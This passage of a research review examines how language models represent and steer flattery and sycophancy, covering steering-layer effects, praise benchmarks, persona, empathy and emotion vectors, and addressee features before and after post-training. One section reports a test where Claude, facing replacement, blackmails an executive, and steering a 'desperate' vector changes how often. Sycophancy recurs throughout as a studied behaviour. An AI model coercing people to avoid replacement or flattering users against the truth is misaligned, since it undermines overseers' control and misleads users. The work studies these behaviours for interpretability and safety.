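In Qwen3-30B, steering first affected the output at around layer 20, about 12 layers after praise became detectable. The team computed a separate direction for each layer. The layer 8 direction detected praise well at that layer, but adding it there did not noticeably change the output. The main experiments used only two steering strengths, 2 and 4, so higher strengths might have had an effect.

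Jain and colleagues found a similar delay. A simple classifier could tell their three styles apart perfectly from layer 14 onwards, but removing a style's directions at layer 18 had little effect. For the two styles without flattery, the effect peaked at layers 22 and 26, where it was 80 times as large as at layer 18.

One possible reason is that the output is sensitive to only a few directions at any layer. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, express the effect of a small push along a direction $v$ as a product of three factors:

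$$\text{effect}\approx\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,Jv)$$

$Jv$ is the change in every token's logit, $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others, and the standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, is large if the push changes the output at all. The second, responsiveness, is large if the concept's tokens are already reasonably likely. The third, alignment, is large if the push raises those tokens' logits more than others'. The effect is near zero if any of these factors is near zero.

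Across four models, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 8 to 13 directions in early layers and 37 to 97 in late ones, out of several thousand, so a praise direction in an early layer could miss the few that affect the output. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found a related pattern for factual concepts in Gemma 2 2B. A small neural network could decode the concepts from the middle layer, but difference-in-means steering had no effect there. Steering worked only in late layers, where the logit lens could also decode the concepts.

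However, steering sometimes starts working in earlier layers. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered agreement in Llama 3 8B most strongly at layer 8 of 32 and had almost no effect at layer 24. The praise results for Llama 3.1 8B also suggest a fairly early start. About 20 of its 32 layers were selective, so the first can't have come after about layer 13. An autoencoder trained on a given layer may contain a feature that detects praise very well but can't be used to steer it.

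### Praise in general or flattery in particular

Vennemeyer and colleagues could separate sycophantic agreement from other agreement because arithmetic problems have correct answers. They didn't separate sycophantic from deserved praise, because whether praise is deserved depends on judgments about the context. Instead, they made all the praise in their data excessive by having users introduce themselves as, for example, mathematics professors at the California Institute of Technology, for whom working out 18 − 12 is too easy to deserve being called brilliant.

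This makes the labels reliable, but the direction may not be specific to flattery. Every reply with praise contained undeserved praise, and the comparison replies contained no praise, so a direction for praise in general would separate the two groups equally well. To tell whether the direction represented flattery or praise in general, the team would have needed replies that warmly praise excellent work.

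Buchan's experiment with agreement lacked such a contrast. He built his direction from cases where the model agreed with the user and cases where it disagreed, without separating true claims from matters of opinion. Subtracting this direction cut the model's habit of agreeing with both sides of a question, such as whether cats or dogs are better, by 88.9%. It also cut agreement with facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14.3%. Subtracting a general praise direction to stop flattery might similarly stop the model from congratulating people on good work.

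The team's measure of praise adds to the uncertainty. They made the steered model complete the words "you are" with a single adjective. A classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model, then labelled each result negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1), and the team averaged the labels. The classifier was 97.9% accurate on 950 test examples, so it measured the adjectives well. But the average can rise without any increase in flattery, as when "you are wrong" becomes "you are here".

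The opening words also make praise easier to produce. Because $r$ contains only zeros and ones, the responsiveness factor in Shafran and Geva's formula equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the total probability of the words of praise. Suppose these words have a probability of 30% after "you are" and 0.1% at the start of an answer to an arithmetic problem. The factors are then 0.46 and 0.03, so the same push would have about 14 times the effect after "you are" if the other factors were equal. The steering results show that the direction can change which adjective the model produces once it has begun to describe the user, but not how often it would make the model start praising a user unprompted.

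### Measuring excessive praise

*Sycophantic Praise*, a 2026 benchmark by Vennemeyer and colleagues, accounts for deserved praise by scoring how much the observed praise exceeds the warranted praise. The score therefore requires estimates of both.

For the first, GPT-5.4 labels each sentence of a reply that praises the user, the user's way of working or the result, and rates its intensity from 0 to 1. The ratings add up to the observed praise for each of these three targets. The warranted praise depends on the quality of the contribution, $V$, and the quality expected of that user, $E$, both between 0 and 1. Fitted to human judgments, the formula for each target is

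$$W=\frac{3.22}{1+e^{\,1.34-4.23\,(V-E)}}.$$

Suppose a child is expected to get 10% of such problems right and an engineer 95%. If both answer correctly, $V=1$ and the formula allows the child 2.97 units of praise and the engineer 0.79. If the engineer gets it wrong, the engineer's allowance falls to about 0.02.

To fit and test the measure, two of the researchers judged whether the praise in 1,000 replies was excessive. The two schoolteachers mentioned earlier made their own judgments as an independent check. The table shows the AUROC of several measures against both sets of judgments.

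| Measure | Researchers' judgments | Teachers' judgments |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier trained on the judgments | 0.613 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge, given the full context | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| Validation, indirectness and framing combined | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| Amount of praise alone | 0.851 | 0.758 |
| Praise beyond what is warranted | 0.919 | 0.843 |

The same kind of classifier that was nearly perfect at labelling single adjectives did little better than chance here, because you can't tell from the text of a compliment whether the user deserved it. The third row uses the same three ELEPHANT dimensions that Bohacek and colleagues used to score their steered replies. Separately, validation and framing were at chance, and indirectness reached 0.732. A drop in validation and framing scores would therefore be almost no evidence of a change in excessive praise.

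The benchmark also shows that counting praise overstates flattery. Qwen3 30B, apparently the same model that the team had steered, praised the user in 81.8% of its replies, but excessively in only 29.0%. GPT-5.4 praised the user in 68.4% of its replies, more than four times its rate of excessive praise. Most of the praise was for the user's answer or argument, as in "it's a strong, nuanced answer", rather than for the user as a person. A test that asks the model to complete "you are" misses this kind of praise.

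Models adjusted their praise only slightly to what users deserved. When the team sorted GPT-5.4's conversations into ten groups by warranted praise, the average warranted amount rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, while the observed amount rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. This suggests that much sycophantic praise may come from a general tendency to praise, which responds too little to quality, rather than from a separate process for flattery. In that case, a feature for praise in general could cause flattery even though it doesn't distinguish flattery from deserved praise.

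The benchmark is a limited measure for steering experiments. It requires knowing the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability, which are available for exam questions but seldom for a stranger's poem. Its standard for excessive praise comes from the researchers' own judgments, and they stress that other cultures and settings may call for different standards. Because it counts only praise above the warranted amount, a model that never praised anyone would get a perfect score. Experimenters who steer against flattery would therefore also have to measure whether the model still praises excellent work.

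## Reading another's words and preparing a reply: empathy, emotion and persona directions

The praise direction that Vennemeyer and colleagues found both detects and drives praise, but all the praise in their examples was in the assistant's turn. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model represents "someone is flattering" differently from "I am about to flatter". A monitor meant to give a warning before the model writes anything would need a feature for the second.

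Three lines of research distinguish between speakers or between moments of measurement. They mainly use difference-in-means directions for sycophancy, empathy and emotions rather than flattery features from an autoencoder, so applying their findings to a flattery feature is partly an argument by analogy.

### A sycophancy vector from the model's own replies

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and control a model's character traits. The vectors come from text that the model itself writes. To build one for sycophancy, an experimenter asks the model the same questions under system prompts that encourage sycophancy and under system prompts that encourage the opposite. In the version used in *Persona Matters* (2026), a second model rates the replies, and the experimenter keeps only those that score at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the intended trait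 and for coherence. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits including sycophancy, averages the residual stream over all the tokens of each reply. The vector is the mean activation for the sycophantic replies minus the mean for the others.

Such a vector reflects a model as it writes, but it may also partly represent the instruction to be sycophantic, which is still in the model's context. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared the level of sycophancy requested in a system prompt with the model's score on a sycophancy vector. The requested level explained a little over half of the variance in the score. This is a moderate link, and it doesn't show how well the score predicts what the model will write.

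Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, compared two sycophancy directions in Qwen2.5-7B. One came from the last token of the prompt, and the other, the persona vector, was averaged over the reply. They instructed the model to be sycophantic on 300 questions and steered against each direction, moving the model's state by twice the natural difference between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions. Steering against the prompt direction while the model read the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap in judged sycophancy between the two instructions. Steering against the persona vector during the reply closed 21.0%, and doing both closed 74.9%.

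These figures suggest that much of the sycophancy depends on the model's state before it starts to reply. But the two interventions also differed in layer and direction, and the one during the reply began only after the model had generated its first token. If that token already commits the model to a compliment, later steering can change less. The judge gave a single score for sycophancy, so the result doesn't separate praise from agreement.

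A second experiment measured how much sycophancy passes through the persona vector at its natural strength. Let $h^+$ be the model's state under the sycophantic instruction, $h^-$ its state at the same point under the opposite instruction, and $v$ the persona vector scaled to length 1. The replacement

$$h' = h^{+}+\left(v\cdot(h^{-}-h^{+})\right)v$$

changes the state only along $v$, and only to a value that the model reaches by itself. The team then measured the model's preference for a stored sycophantic answer over a stored normal one, as the difference in average log-probability per token. The preference was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the opposite one. Replacing the part along $v$ removed 29.7% of this difference. Replacing everything except that part removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.8%. The remainder presumably reached the output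 through the prompt tokens, which still contained the sycophantic instruction.

The persona vector is therefore a cause of sycophancy in this model, but it accounts for less than a third of the natural effect. No one has yet run this kind of test on the praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Steering also acted through far fewer connections in the model than ordinary sycophancy did. The team searched for the connections between attention and feed-forward components that carry each effect. Steering with the persona vector lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. The score was 39.4 when the effect was confined to 2,998 connections, and 80.0 when those connections were blocked. The team needed about 100,000 connections to keep most of the sycophancy that the instruction produced. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the first search covered only the layers from the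 steering point onwards and the second covered the whole model. Still, finding the path by which a flattery feature affects the output when steered would not be enough to explain how the model normally flatters.

### Empathy while reading and while answering

Persona vectors come from the model's own replies, but a direction can also come from replies that someone else wrote. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) compared empathy directions from both sources in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The study used EPITOME, a collection of mental-health support exchanges labeled for different kinds of empathy. *Recognition* means showing that one understands the other person's experience, and *Resonance* means responding with warmth or feeling.

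For each kind, Jisun had the models read 100 exchanges in which the counselor's reply scored high and 100 in which it scored low. The reading direction was the difference between the two sets' average states at the last token. For the answering direction, Jisun had the models write their own replies to 50 exchanges with high Recognition and 50 with low, then averaged the states over the tokens of those replies.

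The reading direction for Recognition and the answering direction had a cosine of 0.20 in Llama, 0.13 in Gemma and 0.18 in Qwen, or angles of about 78 to 83 degrees. They are nearly perpendicular, but their cosines are roughly ten times those typical of two random directions.

The design gives only weak support for the conclusion that models represent empathy separately in reading and in writing. Jisun sorted the models' replies by the empathy in the exchange they were answering, without checking how empathetic the replies were. All the replies also came from the same instruction to act as an empathetic counselor. If a model wrote equally warm replies to both groups, the answering direction would reflect the difference between the exchanges, not a difference in the model's own empathy. Averages over 50 or 100 examples are also noisy in a space with thousands of dimensions, which lowers the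 cosine. Computing the same direction twice from separate examples would show how much of the angle is due to noise.

Neither direction gave reliable control. Steering with the answering direction changed the ratings by at most 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Steering with the reading direction for Resonance raised a classifier's score for emotional warmth (on a scale from 0 to 2), but by only part of the natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts, as the table shows.

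| Model | Increase from steering with Resonance | Natural gap | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.29 | 1.10 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 1.39 | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | 1.29 | 4% |

The effect in Qwen appears to be specific to warmth. It was larger than the effect of any of 12 random directions of the same length, and steering with Recognition didn't raise the warmth score. So a direction learned entirely from reading someone else's words can change what a model writes, though less than its success as a detector might suggest. This gap between detection and steering was even wider for the invented-entity detector in Gemma 2.

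Removing the Recognition direction at every layer of Gemma lowered the classifier's score for understanding from 0.31 to 0.11, compared with removing random directions. It also made the replies about a third shorter. GPT-4o's ratings fell too, but most of that drop disappeared after Jisun adjusted for length, while the drop in the classifier's score did not. Gemma may therefore need this direction to express understanding, even though adding more of it had no measurable effect.

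### Whether the instrument could have detected an effect

Adding the Recognition direction left the classifier's score for understanding flat in all three models. This would be evidence against a causal role for the direction only if the classifier could have detected a change, so Jisun also tested the classifier.

The first check compared replies to someone in distress with replies to factual questions, which should show much less empathy. Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, measured how well the classifier separated them. For warmth, $d$ was between 3.1 and 4.8, so the classifier told the two kinds of reply apart easily. For understanding, $d$ was 0.62 in Llama, 0.67 in Gemma and 0.00 in Qwen, so the classifier couldn't tell them apart in Qwen.

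The second check tested something closer to what steering might change. Jisun wrote 16 pairs of equally warm replies, with only one reply in each pair naming what the person was going through. The classifier scored that reply higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, which could easily happen by chance. One reason for this weak result is that the classifier did not assign the middle level of its scale to any of 617 test replies. Jisun therefore describes the effect of adding Recognition as unmeasurable rather than absent.

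It is unknown whether readers would notice the improvement measured by the classifier's score. Six volunteers saw no consistent difference in Qwen's steered replies, but this result is uninformative because they also did barely better than guessing on pairs of replies that Jisun had written to differ in warmth, choosing the warmer one in 23 of 42 decisions.

The same check would suit flattery. Before concluding that a feature has no effect, an experimenter should confirm that the flattery score distinguishes gushing feedback on a mediocre poem from fair, friendly feedback on the same poem. Distinguishing gushing from insults, as Bohacek and colleagues' classifiers did, is too easy a test. This check matters less for a positive result, because a score that changed was evidently sensitive enough to register a difference. The score may still be measuring the wrong thing, such as emotional vocabulary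 instead of empathy.

### Emotion vectors just before a reply

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, separated the user's words from the coming reply more directly. They studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 topics. Each story was to show a character feeling the emotion without naming it. They ran the stories back through the model, averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onwards, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues. These vectors were therefore built from text about fictional characters rather than about the assistant.

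Stories written under a ban on naming the emotion still contain words associated with it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the procedure with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors reproduced much of the evidence that the stories' emotions can be decoded, including on new topics. Successful decoding is therefore weak evidence that a model represents an emotion as more than a list of associated words.

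Another of the team's tests changes only a number, so word lists can't explain the result. A user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one version and 8,000 mg, a life-threatening amount, in the other. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, especially at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The user expresses no fear in either version, so the vector can't simply be tracking the user's mood. It reflects either the danger of the situation or the alarm appropriate to the reply.

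To compare the two moments, the team wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the emotion the team expected in the reply. In one message, a user mentions having put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The team measured the emotion vectors at a full stop near the end of the user's message and again at the colon before the reply. The correlation between the two measurements was only 0.11. The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

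They then let Claude write 20 tokens of each reply. The values at the colon explained 76% of the variance in the average values during the reply (a correlation of 0.87), and the values at the full stop explained 35% (0.59). The last token before the reply therefore carries information about the reply that the user's message alone doesn't show. But the comparison used only eight prompts, and it tested how well these values predicted the vectors' activity during the reply, not a reader's judgment of its tone. A vector such as "loving", which is high before and during many of Claude's replies, may also raise the correlation without distinguishing one reply from another.

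### The present speaker and the other speaker

A model that reads a conversation has to distinguish the two speakers' emotions. To find out how Claude does this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, assigning each speaker a random emotion. The random assignment matters because speakers in ordinary conversations often share a mood, so a vector for one speaker's emotion would also pick up the other's. They then computed four vectors for each emotion, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose words Claude was processing.

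| | During the human's words | During the assistant's words |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors were very similar to each other, and so were the two other-speaker vectors. Present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular. The results barely changed when the team replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". Claude's emotion vectors therefore differ mainly by whether the emotion belongs to whoever is speaking or to whoever isn't. The team found no separate set of vectors for the assistant's own emotions, although they can't rule one out.

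The two kinds of vector also have different effects when used for steering. The team sent Claude the message "Hi, Claude." When steered with the present-speaker vector for fear, Claude wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help. The other-speaker vector for fear made it tell the user that they were safe, and the one for anger made it apologize. Several of the steered replies were garbled, so these examples are more useful as illustrations of the difference than as measurements of it.

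If models represent flattery in the same way, "someone is flattering" and "I am about to flatter" could be the same representation at different tokens. A present-speaker feature for flattery would be active on a courtier's speech, a user's praise for the assistant, and the assistant's own flattery. Raising it while the assistant speaks would cause the assistant to flatter the user. The praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fits this description, since it is active on characters flattering a ruler and makes Claude flatter as they do when clamped. But nobody has tested whether that feature distinguishes speakers.

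An other-speaker representation could also cause flattery without representing it. When the team steered with the other-speaker vector for pride, Claude asked how the user's interview had gone and remarked that they seemed to be doing well. The present-speaker vectors closest to this one included "amazed" (cosine 0.29) and "thankful" (0.27). A feature that detects a user's pride in a poem might therefore also promote an admiring reply. This is only a possibility, because the cosines are small and may partly reflect which pairs of emotions the generated dialogues portrayed most convincingly.

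### Vectors that are active during a behaviour, with and without an effect

The same vector can be active when Claude reads other people's words and then when it produces its own. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a public summary of the research, describes a test in which Claude works as an email assistant at a fictional company. Claude learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The "desperate" vector was active as Claude read the executive's pleas for secrecy, and again as it reasoned about its own situation and decided to blackmail him.

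Steering confirmed that this vector affects the outcome. In one version of the test, an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time without steering. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of a residual stream vector, raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 0%.

A vector for hidden anger gave a different result. The team built it from dialogues in which a character has reason to be angry but shows another emotion. It was active while Claude wrote its politely worded blackmail email, but steering with vectors of this kind had little or no effect on how often Claude blackmailed someone. The desperation vector was also active during this behaviour, but only it clearly helped cause the blackmail, a difference that couldn't have been found by measuring the two vectors' activity on the transcript.

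Sometimes, however, a vector's activation does predict the effect of steering with it. The team measured Claude's preferences among 64 activities by asking it to choose between pairs of them, then steered with 35 emotion vectors while Claude read the descriptions. The vectors whose activation had correlated most strongly with the preferences also changed them most when used for steering (r = 0.85). For the two vectors that the team examined in detail, "blissful" and "hostile", activation predicted preferences about equally well across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

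### Warmth, sycophancy and harshness

In the study's sycophancy experiment, users made very unlikely claims. One believed his late grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. Claude rarely agreed outright, but it often softened its reply. The "loving" vector was strongly active on sentences that validated the user's experience and less active where Claude gently offered another explanation.

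To test whether the emotion vectors play a causal role, the team used conversations in which a user objects to Claude's earlier answer and Claude can either stand by it or give in. They scored the replies for sycophancy and harshness (unnecessary criticism or negativity). Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy. Subtracting any of them reduced sycophancy but made Claude harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made Claude harsher, but the effects on sycophancy were mixed and depended on how strongly the vector was applied.

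One example shows the change at a steering strength of 0.1, a tenth of the typical length of the residual stream. A user said their paintings predicted the future and they were now afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained coincidence and selective memory, and suggested sealing a dated painting as a test. With "loving" added, it told the user not to fear their "gift" and wrote that their art connects past, present and future "in ways beyond understanding". With "loving" subtracted, it rejected the claim more bluntly than it had without steering. With "calm" subtracted, it swore, said the user was having a mental breakdown and demanded in capital letters that they see a psychiatrist.

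The team scored whether Claude gave in, which is closer to sycophantic agreement than to praise. But the reply with "loving" added also praised the user's "extraordinary intuition", so praise and agreement increased together, as they did in the reply about the roses. This differs from Vennemeyer and colleagues' results in the Qwen models, where steering praise barely changed agreement. A vector for affection may increase both because affectionate people tend to praise and agree, even if each behaviour also has its own direction.

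The experiment suggests that a search for features active on flattery could miss some of its causes. The "loving" vector represents affection and is active in many sincere replies, but raising it makes Claude more sycophantic. Suppressing it would also make Claude less kind. Any test of a flattery feature should therefore score the steered replies for harshness as well as flattery, because the demand to see a psychiatrist would count as an improvement if only flattery were scored.

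### Whose words, and which token

Experimenters testing a flattery feature should record which token they measure and whose words the model is processing at that point. A single average over a conversation would combine the user's compliments to the assistant, the assistant's plan for its reply, and the flattery it has already written.

The token with the highest activation can be misleading. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, built the same 171 emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B. At least 52% of them peaked on tokens that couldn't themselves express a concept. When a document contained the emotion word, the peak fell on it only 6.1% of the time. A flattery feature might similarly peak on a comma after a compliment, and a researcher who looked only at that token would misread the feature.

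Vennemeyer and colleagues compared token positions within replies in Llama 3.3 70B and found that the final token gave the clearest and most stable signal for detecting flattery. It isn't the best token for studying the cause, because by then the model has processed the whole compliment. A high activation there could be a result of the flattery and is weak evidence of what produced it.

Measuring the feature at the last token before the reply avoids this problem, because the model hasn't yet written any flattery. But the feature's activation at that token is the same for every reply to a given prompt, since the model has processed the same text, so it can't explain why one sampled reply flatters and another doesn't. The activations differ only after the replies' words do, and from then on the feature may be responding to those words.

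The experimenter therefore has to compare prompts. In the blackmail study, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the prompt and sampled 50 replies to each. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" activity at the colon before the reply. Six versions are too few for a precise estimate, but the same design would work for flattery with more prompts. Users could share a mediocre poem, share an excellent one, ask for a summary of a courtier's speech, or flatter the assistant while asking a factual question. The experimenter would then measure the correlation between the feature's activation just before the reply and the share of replies that contain excessive praise. All the prompts should come from a user speaking to the assistant, because otherwise a feature that only tracks whether the model is addressing a user would look like a predictor of flattery.

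Even a high correlation would leave two explanations. The feature could be helping to cause the flattery, or it could be detecting something in the prompt, such as a beginner's hope for approval, that leads to flattery by another route. To tell them apart, the experimenter could take the feature's activation from a prompt that seldom leads to flattery and substitute it at the same point in one that often does. Both values occur in the model without intervention, so the test wouldn't depend on extreme steering. If the replies became less flattering, the feature would be contributing to flattery at its natural strength. If they didn't, the experimenter should repeat the substitution at every token from that point to the end of the reply before ruling out a causal role, because the model may compute the same information again at later tokens.

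## The same feature before and after post-training: recognising an addressee

Flattery is addressed to someone, so a feature that tracks whether the model is talking to someone would be active during most flattery, and might also help cause it. One way to investigate is to compare a model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If a feature detects an addressee in both versions, but increasing its activation makes only the assistant more sycophantic, then whether a feature causes sycophancy depends on the rest of the model as well as on what the feature detects.

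In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) compare the same feature before and after post-training in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They use the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's term "addressivity" for the way an utterance is directed at someone. For example, "The door is open" addresses someone in a note to a neighbour but nobody in a grammar book. They hypothesise that post-training links addressing someone with pleasing them, because it teaches the model to do both. Their tests measure reassurance, evasiveness and giving in rather than exaggerated praise, so they bear on flattery only indirectly.

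### Three cues and the features they select

The team studied three cues that a text has an addressee. The *template* cue is the chat format, whose markers separate the user's turn from the assistant's. The *context* cue is an instruction such as "Respond to what the user says" rather than "Continue the following text". The *pronoun* cue is the first person, which attributes an opinion to the person in the conversation, as in "I think the answer is B" rather than "My friend thinks the answer is B".

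The team took 500 inputs from each of four datasets, which cover social dialogue, trivia questions and task requests. For each cue, they gave the model the same content with and without the cue and averaged every feature's activation over the tokens of the response. A feature's score is its mean over the inputs with the cue minus its mean over those without it. The feature with the highest score represents the cue, and the one with the lowest score, which is more active without the cue, represents its opposite. The team searched the base and post-trained models separately, each with its own autoencoder, and looked for a template feature only in the post-trained ones. When they repeated the search for the context and pronoun features with differently worded cues, they found the same features every time.

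For the context cue, they kept only cases where the model replied when told to reply and continued the text when told to continue it. The context feature may therefore track whether the model is replying rather than whether it recognises an addressee.

### Removing the features' directions

To check that the features help a model recognise addressees, Sun and colleagues used logs from an online chat about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had four participants, and the model had to name the person the next message was for. The team removed a feature's direction $d$, written as a row of numbers with length 1, from every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

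$$W'=W-Wd^{\top}d.$$

This change prevents every layer from writing along $d$. It reduced accuracy in most cases, in both base and post-trained models. Without the change, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate, which suggests that they learn to recognise an addressee during pretraining.

The test gives weaker support to the individual features. The team used it to choose each feature's layer, keeping the direction whose removal reduced accuracy most, so some of the drops may be partly due to chance. They also don't report removing random directions for comparison. A direction that helps the model read chat logs in general would also pass this test.

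### Steering before and after post-training

The team then steered with each feature at every token. The table shows three measures before and after raising the context feature. The first two come from *ELEPHANT* (2025), applied to forum posts whose posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. They measure how much more often the model reassured the poster, or accepted the poster's framing, than human commenters did. The third is the share of correct answers that the model abandoned when the user doubted them and asked if it was sure.

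| Model | Validation | Framing | Correct answers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.58 → 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B, post-trained | 0.50 → 0.81 | 0.24 → 0.37 | 0.75 → 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0.36 → 0.46 | 0.72 → 0.75 |

Across all features and measures, steering had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for post-trained Gemma and 54 of 60 for post-trained Llama. It did so in none of 32 comparisons for base Gemma and four of 32 for base Llama. The post-trained Llama count includes one feature twice because the template and pronoun cues both selected it. Steering with random features at the same layer and strength gave an average validation score of 0.47 in post-trained Gemma, so an arbitrary disturbance doesn't explain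 the rise to 0.81.

Raising the opposite context feature made the post-trained models less sycophantic. Validation fell to 0.41 in Gemma and 0.25 in Llama, with no meaningful loss of conversational quality. The team did not remove the addressee feature, so this result doesn't show that the models need it to be sycophantic. In Llama, some of the reduction may not be specific to these features. Random features gave framing scores of 0.24 to 0.28, also below the unsteered 0.36, although these runs used only 100 examples and the sample may explain the difference.

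Steering had some effect on base Llama. When the opposite context feature was raised, the share of correct answers the model abandoned fell from 0.48 to 0.29, a larger change than the same kind of steering produced in post-trained Llama (0.72 to 0.67). But raising the pronoun feature and raising its opposite both increased the share, to 0.56 and 0.58, so the effects in the base model didn't consistently match the features' meanings.

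A higher validation score may partly reflect ordinary warmth. *FIGS* (2026) found that this measure counts any acknowledgement of a user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. Post-trained Gemma also abandoned more correct answers, which warmth alone wouldn't explain.

### Floor effects, strength and mismatched features

The base models' validation scores were close to the human rate, so they had little room to fall. A model that seldom writes reassuring replies may also need stronger steering before it starts writing them. This floor effect could explain the validation results but not the framing results. Before steering, base Gemma accepted the author's framing more often than post-trained Gemma did, yet the context feature still had almost no effect on that rate.

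The base models' scores are also less reliable. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that some replies from other base models on the same benchmark were malformed. A base model may also drop an answer because its answers are unstable, rather than because the user objected. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, wrote moral verdicts into a partly trained OLMo-3 7B's side of the conversation, and the model abandoned 46% of them after a neutral remark. Sun and colleagues didn't include a neutral remark for comparison.

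The difference in steering strength is a more serious problem for the comparison. For each feature, the team chose the strength that had the most effect on a small sample while keeping accuracy on general-knowledge questions within 5% of normal. For the context feature, this was 70 in post-trained Gemma and 7 in the base model. The team had selected the feature in each model by its average difference in activation, which was about 1.9 in the post-trained model and 2.2 in the base model. The steering strength was therefore about 36 times that difference in the post-trained model, but only about three times in the base model. At a strength of 70, post-trained Gemma's accuracy also fell from 71.5% to 66.6%, which suggests some general damage.

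Gemma's pronoun features allow a fairer comparison, because the base model was steered more strongly than the post-trained model (7 against 5) at the same layer. Validation rose from 0.50 to 0.62 in the post-trained model but stayed at 0.04 in the base model, so unequal steering strength doesn't entirely explain the contrast. However, the paper reports that removing the base model's pronoun direction at this layer garbled the output, so the Ubuntu test provides no support for that feature.

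Features in the two versions may also not correspond. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that the autoencoders shared 30% of their features. Sun and colleagues used autoencoders trained on different models, and even if both contained an addressee feature, one feature might have captured more of the concept than the other. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that separate autoencoders can divide the same small set of directions into different features, so comparing groups of features might be more reliable than comparing single ones.

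The mismatch is worse for Llama because its two autoencoders were also trained with different methods. The base model's autoencoder came from a collection called Llama Scope, and the post-trained model's was a type called BatchTopK. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of features for single words, describes Llama Scope features as locally redundant and BatchTopK features as causally anchored. A weaker effect in base Llama could therefore come from its autoencoder rather than the model.

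### The same feature in both models

Sun and colleagues dealt with much of this problem in a second experiment by using the context feature from the base model's autoencoder in both versions of the model. They also made the answers binary. In one task, the model judged whether a forum post's author was in the wrong, and siding with the author counted as sycophantic. In the other, the user stated a false answer and asked whether it was right, and "Yes" counted as sycophantic.

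The team measured the change in the share of sycophantic answers and in the logit difference, the sycophantic answer's logit minus the other answer's. They also tested whether the addressee feature affects a sycophancy feature in a later layer. This was the feature whose activation differed most between sycophantic and other answers, at a layer where ablating it reduced sycophancy in both versions. If $A$ is its average activation and $A_{\text{removed}}$ is its activation after ablation of the addressee feature, then

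$$\text{suppression}=\frac{A-A_{\text{removed}}}{A}.$$

A value of 1 means that the sycophancy feature switched off completely, and a negative value means that it became more active.

| Task and model | Change in sycophantic answers (percentage points) | Change in logit difference | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum verdicts | | | |
| Gemma, base | 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0.09 |
| Gemma, post-trained | 7.8 | 1.74 | 0.74 |
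| Llama, base | 19.8 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Llama, post-trained | 36.8 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| False answers | | | |
| Gemma, base | 2.5 | −0.09 | −1.97 |
| Gemma, post-trained | 36.4 | 5.22 | −0.11 |
| Llama, base | 0.0 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Llama, post-trained | 0.4 | 1.80 | 0.98 |

In every pair, the logit difference increased more in the post-trained version. An increase of 1.74 multiplies the odds of the sycophantic answer by about 5.7, and an increase of 0.10 multiplies them by 1.1.

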